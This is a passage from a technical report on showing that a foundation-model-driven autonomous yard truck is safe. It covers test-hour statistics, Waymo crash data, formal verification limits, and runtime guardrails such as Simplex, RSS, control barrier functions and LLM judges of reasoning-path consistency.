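Accuracy is the hardest to show. TR 5469 suggests that one could argue a simulated scene is realistic if human observers cannot tell it from a real one. This is weak evidence when the model being tested is a neural network, which may react to textures that people don't notice. It would be better to run the model on each real scene and its simulated copy, then check whether it proposes the same path for both.

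More simulated runs cannot reveal failures caused by something the simulator leaves out. Suppose one real encounter in 1,000 involves a cloud of exhaust steam that the simulator doesn't render, and the model fails in every such encounter. The true failure rate would then be at least 20 times the limit, however many simulated encounters the model passed. Ullrich and colleagues therefore recommend that developers return gradually from simulation to real vehicles, improving both the simulator and the system as they find differences.

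### Giving credit for earlier evidence

A builder may also have grounds for confidence before counting any hours, such as laboratory tests or a good record with similar systems. Conservative Bayesian inference uses such evidence without overstating it. The assessor states only a belief they can defend, such as 90% confidence that the failure rate is below some figure. The calculation then finds the least favourable starting beliefs consistent with that statement.

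Suppose the assessor has confidence *a* that the truck's failure rate is no higher than *p*, and wants 95% confidence that it is no higher than *b*. For failure-free running, the method requires

T = ln(19(1 − a)/a) / (b − p) hours.

An assessor who is already 90% confident that the failure rate is below 10⁻⁸ needs about 8.3 million hours of testing to show that it is below 10⁻⁷, compared with 30 million hours without prior evidence. At 50% initial confidence, the assessor needs about 33 million hours, so the prior evidence saves no testing.

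Builders therefore get this saving if they already have good reason to believe the system is ten times better than required. According to *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, that belief can come from independent tests, a rigorous development process and experience with comparable systems. A company that buys a foundation model knows little about its development, so it would struggle to justify 90% confidence.

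### When the log omits the type of failure

The same study, by Salako and Muhammad at City St George's, University of London, examines what happens when operational records lack detail. Their example is a monitor that either allows a driving system's proposed action or intervenes, as the truck's guardrail does. The monitor can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger, but a basic log may record only that it failed.

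Salako and Muhammad's analysis is mathematical and uses illustrative numbers instead of fleet data. Their assessor starts out 90% confident that the monitor makes at most about 1.1 errors per ten billion decisions. The assessor also assumes that no monitor is perfect, and sets a minimum either for the total error probability or for the probability of each type of error. Four theorems cover both kinds of minimum, each with logs that record the failure type and logs that don't.

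All four theorems require the same amount of evidence as long as the monitor never fails, but the amounts differ after a single failure. The table shows how many more failure-free decisions the assessor needs to regain 95% confidence if the failure follows about 900 billion correct decisions.

| Failure type in the log | Assumed minimum | Further decisions needed |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | Either assumption | About 10 billion |
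| Recorded | A minimum for each type | About 10 trillion |
| Recorded | A minimum for the total only | No number is enough |

The last result comes from an extreme but permissible belief. With a minimum only for the total, the assessor cannot rule out that a good monitor's only errors are missed dangers, never needless interventions. Under that belief, one needless intervention would prove that the monitor isn't good, and no later record could change that.

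The less detailed log thus leads to the more optimistic conclusion, even though the assessor used a method designed to be cautious. Salako and Muhammad's remedy is to calculate the result for every possible mix of failure types and use the worst one. An operator could avoid part of the problem by recording the type of each failure, but the type isn't always easy to determine. After the truck brakes, nobody can observe whether it would have hit someone. The analyst has to work that out, usually with a simulation, so even records from real vehicles can depend on a simulator's accuracy.

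Their calculations also show that if the assessor has some doubt that successive decisions are independent, confidence rises at first as failure-free decisions accumulate, then eventually falls towards zero. This is because a long run without failures may simply mean that conditions stayed easy.

### Waymo's crash record

Fleet data is the most realistic evidence, and the robotaxi company Waymo publishes the most useful set. The figures it released on 24 September 2026 cover 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026 in the Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta areas.

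| Crash outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |

Waymo's vehicles were in 7 crashes that injured pedestrians, compared with 93 predicted by the benchmark. The improvement was smallest for rear-end injury crashes, where there were 88 against a predicted 169.

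Waymo built the benchmark from police crash records and traffic volumes in the same areas. It left out freeways and gave more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It also raised the human rate for "any reported injury" because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. The comparison doesn't adjust for time of day, and none of the cities gets much snow.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, independently compared the crash rates of Waymo's driverless cars and human drivers. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. The researchers removed duplicate reports and minor scrapes, and kept only crashes that a person would probably have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes. TechSpot's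 *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people.

Together, the two comparisons are strong evidence that Waymo's service has been safer than average human driving in the places where it operates. They are much weaker evidence for a rate as low as the yard truck's target. At an assumed average of 20 mph, 271.3 million miles is about 13.6 million hours, less than half the 30 million needed. Even a perfect record over that time would show only that the rate was below about 2.2×10⁻⁷ per hour. The reduction in serious crashes implies that about three occurred, compared with the benchmark's prediction of about 58.

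The distance is also almost exactly the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated. But their test allowed no deaths, while Waymo's table combines deaths with serious injuries. Their test also assumed a single system that stayed the same over those miles.

### A new version or a new city

*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), a study of insurance pricing, examined 648 Waymo crashes in four cities between June 2025 and April 2026. Waymo used three software versions during those eleven months, on two generations of its driving system. The federal file that lists the crashes doesn't include miles driven, so outsiders cannot calculate a crash rate for each version from that file alone.

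If each version drove a third of the miles, the upper limit on the failure rate for a version with no failures would be three times as high as the limit for the whole fleet. An assessor could pool the miles only after arguing that the changes between versions didn't make the system worse. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) lists retraining and a move to a different city among the changes that make it uncertain whether earlier driving is still relevant.

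Before deploying a new release, Waymo uses a separate safety framework and safety case, rather than its crash rates, to decide whether the release is safe enough. It treats the crash record as a check afterwards. This is sensible because a release has no crash record until people have been exposed to it. Interviews at several companies, reported in *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), suggest that such decisions combine requirements, measurements, benchmarks and engineering judgement, with no universal threshold.

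Results vary by place too. IIHS found Waymo's crash rate 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. In Waymo's own comparison, San Francisco has the largest reduction in injury crashes of any city, at 90%. The two studies don't contradict each other, because they cover different periods and count different crashes, but they would lead to very different predictions for a new city.

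The yard truck's builder can use little of this evidence. Waymo's miles come from a complete vehicle with its own sensors and safeguards, so they don't isolate the contribution of any one model. They were also driven on city streets and include no driving at loading docks. IIHS adds that companies other than Waymo don't publish their driverless mileage, so it is impossible to know how often their vehicles crash.

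### What formal verification can prove

A mathematical proof could in principle replace millions of hours of testing, because it covers every input in a stated range. In *Reluplex*, Katz and colleagues (2017) verified networks designed to advise unmanned aircraft on avoiding collisions. One property they checked was that a network must not output "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Each network had five inputs, 300 hidden units and about 13,000 weights.

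The difficulty grows quickly with size. Each hidden unit in such a network either passes on its input or outputs zero. If a solver cannot determine in advance which will happen, it may have to check both cases, which gives up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations for 300 units. Modern solvers avoid checking most of these combinations by calculating bounds on each layer's output.

Researchers have tried such methods on far larger networks, but they usually aim to prove much less about them. The 2022 edition of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition included VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million weights. The property to be proved was local robustness, meaning that small changes to the pixels of one image don't change the label the network gives it. Such a proof doesn't establish that the label is right or that the network is robust on any other image.

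If the truck's model had seven billion weights, it would be about 50 times the size of VGG-16 and 500,000 times the size of the aircraft networks. In late 2024, Ullrich and colleagues wrote that formal safety proofs could not yet be expected for AI systems so complex, partly because their behaviour depends on the data they receive while running.

Better solvers may reduce the problem of size, but the engineer would still have to write down the property to be proved. The aircraft networks received distances, angles and speeds, so "straight ahead and approaching" was easy to define as a range of numbers. The truck's model receives pixels, and nobody has a formula for every image that contains a crouching worker. The engineer could state that a 1% change in brightness won't alter the truck's path, but proving this would address only a small part of the hazard.

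### What the buyer of a model cannot see

The supplier holds much of the information that could justify confidence in the model before testing. TR 5469 contains questions about whether the data cover every safety-relevant scenario from the hazard analysis and reasonable variations of each, whether the dataset is large and diverse enough, and whether the results stay stable under small changes. The truck's builder can answer these questions only for its own images. The table applies them to the truck, along with others that an assessor would probably ask.

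| Hidden from the builder | Why it matters | What the supplier would have to disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Contents of the training data | A model cannot learn what the data leave out | Sources and dates, with counts of scenes such as workers crouching near vehicles |
| Labels and human ratings | Wrong labels are a main cause of errors in training | Instructions to the people who labelled the data, and measured error rates |
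| Training process | Errors can arise in training even if the data are good | Training objectives, stages, known problems and the reasons for choosing the final version |
| Protection of the data | Someone may have altered the data deliberately | Records of where the data came from and who could change them |
| Earlier test results | Selected successes can hide failures | All relevant tests, including failed ones and versions the supplier rejected |
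| Exact version in use | Evidence about one version may not apply to another | A fixed identifier and notice of every change, including compression |

A supplier may withhold some of this information to protect trade secrets or personal data. An independent assessor could inspect the records under a confidentiality agreement and report the findings to the builder. Alternatively, the supplier could search the training data for the builder.

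Disclosure has limits even when the supplier cooperates fully. A company that trained on billions of web images may not know how many show a person crouching beside a trailer. An automated search could estimate the number, but would probably rely on another learned model to recognise the posture. TR 5469 also warns that a well-designed dataset doesn't guarantee that training will produce the intended behaviour. The builder can use the supplier's records to decide where to test, but not as a substitute for testing.

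### Signs of weak evidence

A high test score is weak evidence if the test data was also in the model's training data. Suppose a model fails on 10% of new scenes but passes every scene it was trained on. If half of the test scenes leaked into training, the apparent failure rate is 5%. TR 5469 recommends keeping training and test data independent, if necessary by using separate teams or organisations. New photographs from the builder's own yards avoid the problem, as long as the builder takes them after the supplier has stopped changing the model and doesn't share them with the supplier. Comparing the model's paths with another model's is a poor substitute. TR 5469 warns that such a comparison is likely to miss gaps in the data if both models were trained on data from the same source.

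A high average score can hide failures in the cases that matter most. In a test of 100,000 scenes, a model could fail all 100 that contain a crouching worker and still score 99.9%. The supplier should report results separately for each hazard, along with the number of scenes tested. That number is often small, and even a perfect result on 100 scenes shows only that the failure rate is below about 3%.

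Sensitivity to small changes is another warning sign. "Take the trailer to dock 6" and "bring that trailer over to dock 6" should lead to the same path, and so should two photographs taken a second apart in an empty yard. TR 5469 lists metamorphic testing as a method for checking this. The tester makes a change that shouldn't matter and checks that the output stays the same. This is especially useful for the truck because the tester doesn't have to decide which of many acceptable paths is correct.

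If the path does change, the builder has to treat wording as a test condition, like fog or glare. A million successful runs with one phrasing would be weak evidence of how the truck responds when a dispatcher words the job differently. The builder also can't multiply its evidence by rewording the instructions for the same scenes, because twenty versions of an instruction across ten scenes give 200 results but still test the model on only ten arrangements of pallets and people.

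## Designing a guardrail around the model

Testing alone can't show that the truck's model meets the target, so the builder needs a guardrail that keeps the truck safe even when the model proposes a dangerous path. The builder must decide what the guardrail observes, what it checks, what it may do when a check fails, and which fallback takes over. Most published designs derive from the Simplex architecture.

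### The Simplex architecture

Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, described the idea in a 2001 paper. A complex controller that nobody can verify runs the machine most of the time. Verified decision logic switches control to a simple, verified controller before the complex one can cause harm. On the yard truck, the foundation model is the complex controller, braking to a stop is the simple one, and the guardrail is the decision logic.

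*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates this with sorting. Suppose engineers have verified a slow sorting program but not a fast one. They let the fast program reorder the items in a list, but not add, delete or change any, and then check that the result is in order. If it isn't, or if the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts the list. The output is always correct, even if the fast program is faulty.

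Nobody can tell from a path alone whether it is the right one, so driving has no equivalent of checking that a list is in order. Sha's solution is for the decision logic to reject any command that might leave the machine unrecoverable and accept every other command without checking whether it is the right one.

Aircraft already work this way. The Boeing 777 has a sophisticated flight controller and a simpler one based on control laws from the 747, which had been in use for over 25 years. The sophisticated controller should keep the aircraft within the conditions the simpler one can handle. Sha also describes an autopilot certified to Level A, the highest level for aviation software, that takes steering commands from a guidance system certified only to Level C. This resembles the D + QM split in ISO 26262.

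Sha's 2001 paper also explains why one simple component may be better than several complex ones. *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, Foo's lecture slides on the paper, gives the paper's model of reliability. For a fixed running time and suitable units, a program of complexity C that receives development effort E works correctly with probability e^(−C/E). If C is 1 and E is 10, that is 90.5%. If three teams split that effort equally, each program works 74.1% of the time, and a majority vote among them is right 83.3% of the time. Voting is therefore less reliable than putting all the effort into one program, even assuming that the three fail independently. A component a tenth as complex would reach 95.1% with a fifth of the original effort. Nobody can measure complexity and effort this precisely, but the model shows why engineers should keep the guardrail small.

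### When to switch

The guardrail must intervene while the truck can still avoid a collision. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes states in which nothing has gone wrong yet from states in which the machine can still avoid failure. For example, a car two feet from a wall and heading toward it at 100 mph hasn't crashed yet, but no controller can prevent the crash.

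For a truck at distance *d* from a fixed obstacle, with speed *v* and braking *b*, the truck can still stop in time if

h = d − v²/(2b) ≥ 0.

Here *h* is the distance left over after a full stop. The guardrail switches to the fallback when *h* falls to a small positive margin that must cover delays and measurement errors. Full braking then keeps *h* from falling further. Engineers call the set of states with *h* ≥ 0 "forward invariant" under braking, because a truck that starts inside it stays inside.

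The guarantee holds only if the distance is correct, the brakes deliver *b* and the obstacle does not move. If worn brakes halve *b*, the guardrail will treat some states as safe when it is already too late to stop in time.

A formula like this is hard to derive for a truck turning with a trailer. As an alternative, Hobbs and colleagues describe simulating the fallback while the machine is running. For each proposed path, the guardrail would calculate where the truck will be a tenth of a second later, simulate braking from there, and accept the path only if the simulated truck stops without touching anything. The simulation has to be accurate, and small errors matter more as the manoeuvre gets longer. It can also miss a collision that occurs between time steps.

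The approach has saved at least one life. In May 2016, an F-16 student pilot lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9 g, and his aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system detected the coming crash, rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system worked without a model of the pilot's behavior. The yard truck's guardrail has a harder job in one respect, because a worker, unlike the ground, may move.

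Engineers must also verify the guardrail arrangement. Sha lists three properties to check: faults in the complex component can't corrupt the simple one, the simple one always runs on time, and it works correctly despite every fault the design is meant to tolerate. Hobbs and colleagues add that a guardrail should increase confidence in a system, not replace all confidence in the main controller.

### Supervision in TR 5469

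Clause 10.2 of TR 5469, in the Bureau of Indian Standards text, gives three architectures that a maker can use alone or together. One is the Simplex arrangement, in which a monitor can switch to a backup that doesn't use AI. In the others, a supervising function can hold the AI within safe limits, or several AI models can vote. The monitor may itself use AI, but the maker then has to consider how independent it is of the AI it monitors.

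Under the clause, the designer of a monitor should consider which faults it detects, how those faults appear during operation, how well different monitors perform, and what the system does after detecting a fault. The clause doesn't set a minimum detection rate, so the maker and the assessor have to agree on one.

It also warns against limits that are too simple. If they are very tight, the AI's behaviour just mimics the limiter, and the maker loses the benefit of using AI. A yard truck that may never exceed 5 km/h or come within three metres of any object would be safe, but it couldn't reverse up to a dock. Limits that depend only on the current input are also unsuitable for a vehicle, because inertia keeps it moving after the command changes.

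### What the guardrail observes

A guardrail's safest source of information is a sensor that the model doesn't use, with a detection method that engineers can analyse. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) builds on one such guardrail, Perception Simplex, which groups lidar points into objects by their geometry without trying to classify them. Under stated conditions, Perception Simplex is certain to detect an obstacle at distance *x* if the obstacle's height is at least *kx* + *m*, where *k* and *m* depend on the lidar and the algorithm's settings.

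This gives the truck a maximum speed. If *k* is 0.03 and *m* is 0.2 metres (invented values), the guardrail is certain to detect a crouching worker 0.8 metres tall from 20 metres away. It is certain to detect a worker lying on the ground, 0.3 metres high, only within 3.3 metres. If the truck reacts in 0.3 seconds and brakes at 5 m/s², it can stop in that distance only if it is travelling below about 16 km/h.

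The guarantee assumes that the sensors work and that every obstacle is stationary. Bansal and colleagues note that it also holds for obstacles moving away, but they treat crossing traffic as an open problem. This is a serious restriction in a yard, where people walk across the truck's path all day.

A guardrail that knows only where objects are will also brake for many that don't matter. The model might know which ones do, but safety designs traditionally keep its outputs away from the guardrail. Synergistic Simplex allows some of them in. Bansal and colleagues draw the driving system as a graph, in which an arrow between two functions means that a fault can pass from one to the other. They then apply a rule to each output, according to its relation to the model's obstacle detector:

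- The guardrail may use an output if no chain of arrows connects it with the obstacle detector in either direction. Their example is the position of the lane.
- It may not use an output that feeds the obstacle detector, because one fault could then defeat both the detector and the guardrail.
- They exclude outputs that depend on the obstacle detector, because using them would create a loop that their proof doesn't cover.

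Given the lane position, the guardrail brakes for an obstacle in the vehicle's own lane, only releases the throttle for one in the next lane, and ignores anything farther away. Bansal and colleagues tested this in the CARLA driving simulator with an end-to-end driving model called TransFuser++. To simulate the model missing an obstacle, they recorded its commands on an empty road and replayed them with a parked obstacle present. They ran each design ten times in each scene.

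| Design | Collisions, obstacle in the lane | Routes completed, obstacle beside the lane |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Guardrail with its own lidar detection only | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Guardrail that also uses the model's lane output | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

The improvement from one completed route to seven is large, but the runs took place in clear daylight without traffic, and the researchers assumed that the lane output was correct. Their proof, which relies on the same assumption, shows that the guardrail still protects against a missed obstacle. If the lane and obstacle outputs are both wrong, their formulas give a higher risk of failure than for a guardrail that ignores the lane.

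They argue that this hardly matters, because a car that misjudges its lane is already in danger, but that isn't always true. A lane edge misplaced by half a metre may be harmless on a road with no other traffic, yet it could lead the guardrail to treat a worker at the edge of the lane as outside it. The independence claim is also doubtful for an end-to-end model. The lane output doesn't feed into the obstacle output, but one network computes both from the same camera and lidar data, so a fault in its shared layers could corrupt both.

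A guardrail can also monitor a learned detector's outputs for signs of failure. Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, wrote a rule that any pedestrian within 30 metres must be detected with a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames. They compiled the rule into a small monitor and tested it in simulation. In 100 difficult scenes, with rain, fog, glare and partly hidden people, the detector violated the rule 31 times, and the monitor caught 29 of those violations. The monitor raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary scenes.

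In both missed cases, the detector had confidently labelled a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue. Yang and Wang propose another rule, that the detector must never call a real pedestrian a statue. But a monitor on the road could apply that rule only if it already knew which objects were pedestrians. A rule that outputs must be consistent works best when the detector recognises a person and then loses track of them, and it offers little protection for a worker whom the detector never recognises.

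### Distance rules

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is the best-known set of distance rules. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, proposed it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-Driving Cars* (2017). For one vehicle following another, the minimum safe distance is

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − u²/(2c),

or zero if the result is negative. The following vehicle has speed *v* and response time *ρ*. During that time it might accelerate at up to *a*, and afterwards it brakes at *b* or harder. The vehicle ahead has speed *u* and can brake no harder than *c*. If the gap becomes smaller than *d*, the following vehicle must respond by braking.

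Suppose the yard truck approaches a stationary worker at 20 km/h (5.56 m/s), with *ρ* = 0.3 s, *a* = 1 m/s² and *b* = 5 m/s². Since *u* is zero, the formula gives

d = 1.67 + 0.05 + 3.43 ≈ 5.1 metres.

On packed snow, where the truck might brake at only 2 m/s², the distance rises to 10.3 metres. The guardrail therefore needs data on the road surface, or it must always use the distance for a poor one. A worker who walks towards the truck at 1.5 m/s covers another 2.2 metres before it stops, so even on dry ground the guardrail would need about 7.3 metres.

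The rule prevents a collision only if the guardrail measures the distance and speeds correctly, the truck brakes as hard as assumed, and other people keep within the assumed limits. Setting the limits for people is partly a decision about responsibility. If a worker sprints out from between two trailers, the truck may follow every rule and still hit them. An assessor who accepts the formula must also decide whether its assumptions about people suit the yard.

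Cruder rules can make driving worse. *Causal Scene Narration* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested one on LMDrive, a driving model built on a seven-billion-parameter language model. The rule braked hard whenever the predicted time to a collision fell below two seconds. It reduced the average driving score of a fine-tuned version from 32.5 to 22.0 over 16 simulated routes, each driven five times. The score combines the distance completed with penalties for infractions, which also got worse. False alarms kept stopping the vehicle until the simulator recorded it as blocked. RSS takes braking ability into account, so it might intervene less often, but the paper didn't test it.

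### Control barrier functions

A distance rule usually leaves the model alone until the truck is too close, and then brakes. A control barrier function intervenes earlier and more gently, by limiting how fast the truck may use up its spare distance. With *h* as defined above, the guardrail requires

dh/dt ≥ −γh,

where engineers choose *γ*. The smaller *h* becomes, the more slowly it may shrink, and at zero it may not shrink at all. For a truck approaching a fixed obstacle, this puts an upper limit on its acceleration of b(γh/v − 1).

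The table shows the limit for an invented case in which the truck moves at 5 m/s (18 km/h), *b* = 5 m/s² and *γ* = 0.5 per second.

| Distance to obstacle | Spare distance *h* | Highest acceleration allowed | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5 m | 10 m | 0 | The truck may hold its speed |
| 7.5 m | 5 m | −2.5 m/s² | The truck must brake at half force |
| 2.5 m | 0 m | −5 m/s² | The truck must brake fully |

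If the model already brakes hard enough, the guardrail leaves its command unchanged. Otherwise, the guardrail substitutes the permitted command closest to the model's. When the guardrail handles both steering and braking, a small optimisation program finds that command many times a second. Hobbs and colleagues recommend such methods where abrupt switching would wear out the actuators or alarm passengers.

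The guarantee depends on the same facts as the switching rule (a correct distance, an accurate model of the brakes and a known obstacle). It also requires that at least one permitted command always exists. Near a single wall, full braking is always permitted. With a worker on one side and a reversing truck on the other, there might be no command that satisfies both limits. The engineers have to rule this out in advance or have a separate fallback ready.

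Finding a suitable *h* for a complicated machine is also hard. TR 5469 notes that the resulting safe sets are typically conservative, and suggests using the barrier to trigger a switch to a conventional controller.

### Detectors of unfamiliar input

The methods so far check where the truck is going. Others check whether the model's input resembles its training data, on the theory that the model is less reliable in unfamiliar conditions. Clause 10.2 of TR 5469 supports such checks but warns that simple boundaries are unlikely to find gaps in the training data, especially for inputs as complex as images. It also warns that a model's confidence is unreliable, since classifiers often give wrong answers with high confidence.

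A common detector uses an autoencoder, a network trained to compress ordinary images and rebuild them. It rebuilds familiar images well and unfamiliar ones badly, so a large error raises an alarm. Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026), in *Drive the Thoughts*, adapted one such detector, SelfOracle, and trained it on about 126,000 simulated driving images. They set its threshold so that about 5% of ordinary images would raise an alarm. They tested it on 100 paths proposed by a driving model, nine of which were unsafe. One version flagged three of the nine unsafe paths and raised 16 false alarms, and another flagged none of the nine and raised three false alarms.

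The sample is small, and the detector might do better in the setting its makers designed it for. But the result points to a weakness of the method, which works only if dangerous scenes look unusual. A crouching worker in good light may look much like every other image of the yard, while a harmless trailer in a new colour may look unusual. An unfamiliar-input detector could reasonably trigger a slowdown in thick fog, but it couldn't support a claim that the truck will brake for a person.

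### Comparing the model's reasoning with its path

Some driving models write a short explanation, such as "slow down for the red traffic light ahead", before they propose a path. A guardrail could check the path against the explanation and raise an alarm if they don't match. This is attractive for a foundation model because the explanation provides something like the specification the model otherwise lacks.

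Yu and colleagues tested the idea on Alpamayo 1.5, an open model from Nvidia with ten billion parameters. They collected 150 explanations with their paths and judged each explanation by hand. A third were unreliable, usually because they described something that wasn't there or that the images didn't support. For example, one involved keeping a distance from a vehicle ahead, but that vehicle was in the next lane. Among the other 100, the path contradicted the explanation in 26 cases. Seven of those 26 paths were unsafe, compared with two of the 74 that matched.

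They then tried to detect the mismatches automatically. The simplest monitor matched fixed phrases to types of movement. The others used a second learned model as a judge, which read the explanation and a list of points along the path and gave a score from 1 to 5. The judges did better when they also received the path's position relative to the lane, because without it a car following a bend can appear to be turning. With that information, Claude Opus 5.5 caught 21 of the 26 mismatches and wrongly flagged four of the 74 consistent paths.

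The next table compares the monitors as safety alarms, using the version of each judge that received the lane information. The distance rule raised an alarm if another road user was inside the area the car could reach within two seconds.

| Monitor | Unsafe paths flagged, of 9 | False alarms, of 91 safe paths | Typical time per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| SelfOracle, better version | 3 | 16 | Not reported |
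| Two-second distance rule | 4 | 33 | Not reported |
| Phrase matching | 2 | 20 | 0.002 s |
| Qwen3.5-4B as judge | 7 | 32 | 30.5 s |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as judge | 7 | 21 | 3.75 s |
| Claude Opus 5.5 as judge | 7 | 18 | Not reported |
| Jev 1.14 as judge | 7 | 38 | 0.10 s |

The judges flagged more unsafe paths than the other monitors did, but most would be too slow for the yard truck. At 20 km/h, the truck would travel about 21 metres while DeepSeek checked one path. Jev, a model that returns probabilities without writing text, was fast enough but raised false alarms on 38 of the 91 safe paths.

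The team could reduce false alarms by accepting more missed detections. With Qwen as the judge, requiring two mismatches in a row before an alarm raised the share of correct alarms from 58% to 88%, but reduced the share of mismatches caught from 88% to 60%. A builder might therefore have the truck slow down after a single alarm and brake hard only after repeated ones.

These figures make the method look better than it is, because the researchers removed the unreliable explanations by hand before testing the judges. A truck in operation couldn't do that. If the model wrote "continue, the path is clear" and drove at a worker it hadn't detected, the explanation and the path would match. The judge is also a learned component, so a builder who relied on it for safety would have to certify it too. It is better used for finding problems during development, or as an extra alarm alongside a guardrail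 that doesn't depend on it.

### Paths that are safe but wrong

A path can avoid every collision and still take the truck somewhere it shouldn't go, such as a bay closed for maintenance. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026) studied this in a simulator by injecting faulty high-level commands that skipped a checkpoint, entered a restricted area or used up the vehicle's remaining budget. In 108 runs of each design, a Simplex guardrail that checked only for driving hazards detected none of these faults, and the vehicle completed its mission 44% of the time, the same as without a guardrail.

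Their alternative predicts each command's effect several steps ahead and rejects the command if the vehicle would break a driving rule or a mission rule. The share of missions completed rose to 73%, and the share of runs that violated a restricted area fell from 31% to 15%. For the yard truck, the builder should decide which of these rules concern safety. Skipping a dock is only an inconvenience, but people may be working in a restricted area. The guardrail would then need its own reliable map of closed bays and its own estimate of the truck's position.

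### What the guardrail may do

When a path fails a check, the simplest response is to reject it and start the fallback. A less drastic option is to tell the model what was wrong and ask for another path. In Synergistic Simplex, the guardrail can send the position of a missed obstacle to the planner, check the new path, and brake only if that path fails too. TransFuser++ couldn't accept this information, so Bansal and colleagues tested the feedback in another simulator with a different planner. The vehicle finished its route in 29 of 39 runs. In the main experiment, both guardrail designs made an emergency stop in every run with an obstacle in the lane, so neither finished a route.

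The second check provides the safety here, since the guardrail doesn't rely on the new path being any safer than the first. But requesting a new path takes time, so the builder needs to set a deadline after which the truck brakes regardless. The guardrail has to include the distance traveled during that delay in its stopping distance.

Permanent limits on steering or speed can interfere with good driving, even if they look harmless. Li and colleagues added a Simplex-style monitor to LMDrive. It would switch to a rule-based driver if the model's path pointed the wrong way before a junction, or if the vehicle was stuck with the throttle on. The monitor never switched in the 96 route runs they logged. The monitor's software also capped steering at 80% of the maximum and throttle at 90%, even when nothing was wrong.

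With the model's usual instructions, the monitor barely changed the driving score, which rose from 32.5 to 33.2. When Li and colleagues gave the model clearer descriptions of hazards, the score rose to 40.5, but adding the monitor reduced it to 35.7. They think the better-informed model steered more sharply to avoid hazards and the cap cut those manoeuvres short.

The explanation is plausible, since the monitor did nothing else, but they didn't repeat the test without the cap, and the two scores' confidence intervals overlap slightly. For an assessor, the more important result may be that the monitor never switched in 96 runs. Such a guardrail might be unnecessary, or it might be checking for the wrong faults, and its log would look the same in either case. The builder has to inject faults to find out whether it works.

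### The fallback

The fallback must be able to keep the truck safe from any state in which the guardrail might activate it. Hobbs and colleagues describe this as reaching a "backup set", a group of states in which the machine can remain indefinitely. For a ground vehicle, this usually means standing still in a safe place. An aeroplane can't stop, so its backup set might be a circle it can fly at a safe height.

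On the closed site, the yard truck can stop almost anywhere, so the fallback needs only brakes. The builder can make them engage if the guardrail's computer or lidar stops responding. This still needs some care, because a truck that brakes too hard in a bend may jackknife.

The road version needs a fallback that can steer to a safe stopping place, so the fallback has to detect the road edge and other traffic without relying on the model. In effect, the builder must certify a small automated driver. Research designs can make this look easier than it is. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the simulator gave the rule-based driver the exact position of every other road user, information no real truck would have.

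The builder also has to decide when the model gets control back. If the model regains control as soon as the check passes, the truck may lurch between driving and braking. Hobbs and colleagues call the alternative a latched design, in which the fallback keeps control until a stated condition is met. The yard truck might stay stopped until its lidar has shown a clear path for two seconds or, if the guardrail itself has failed, until a person has checked the area.

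### Company designs

Companies that put learned driving models on the road use several of these ideas. Waymo uses a separate validation layer on the vehicle to check the paths its models generate. Nvidia runs a conventional driving stack in parallel with its end-to-end model, which is close to Simplex if the conventional stack can always take over in time. Mobileye builds one perception system from cameras and another from radar and lidar, and applies RSS to the driving decisions.

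An assessor can't tell from the architecture alone which component carries an integrity level. They would also need the safety requirement allocated to each component, its ASIL, and evidence that the component can meet the requirement when the learned model is wrong.

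## Testing whether the guardrail reduces the uncertainty or moves it

A guardrail is useful only if it works on the occasions when the model fails. As in the demand-rate calculation for Level C, the yard truck's rate of dangerous failures is

h = u × m,

where *u* is the number of unsafe proposals per hour and *m* is the probability that the guardrail misses a proposal, given that the proposal is unsafe. A run of bad paths counts as one proposal. If the model makes one unsafe proposal per thousand hours and the guardrail misses one in ten thousand of them, then

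h = 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁷ per hour.

That is one dangerous failure in ten million hours, right at the limit of the truck's target.

### What a shared cause does to the rate

The condition "given that the proposal is unsafe" matters a great deal. Engineers who test the guardrail with randomly placed obstacles learn how often it misses an obstacle in general. They need to know how often it misses the ones that the model has also missed. Suppose 1% of unsafe proposals have a cause that also blinds the guardrail, such as the wet plastic sheet that hides a worker from both the cameras and the lidar. Then

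m = 0.99 × 10⁻⁴ + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 0.0101,

and the truck's rate rises to about 10⁻⁵ per hour, a hundred times the target and slightly too high even for SIL 1.

| Unsafe proposals with a shared cause | Guardrail's miss rate *m* | Dangerous failures per hour | One failure in |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0001 | 1.0×10⁻⁷ | 10 million hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.0002 | 2.0×10⁻⁷ | 5 million hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.0011 | 1.1×10⁻⁶ | 910,000 hours |
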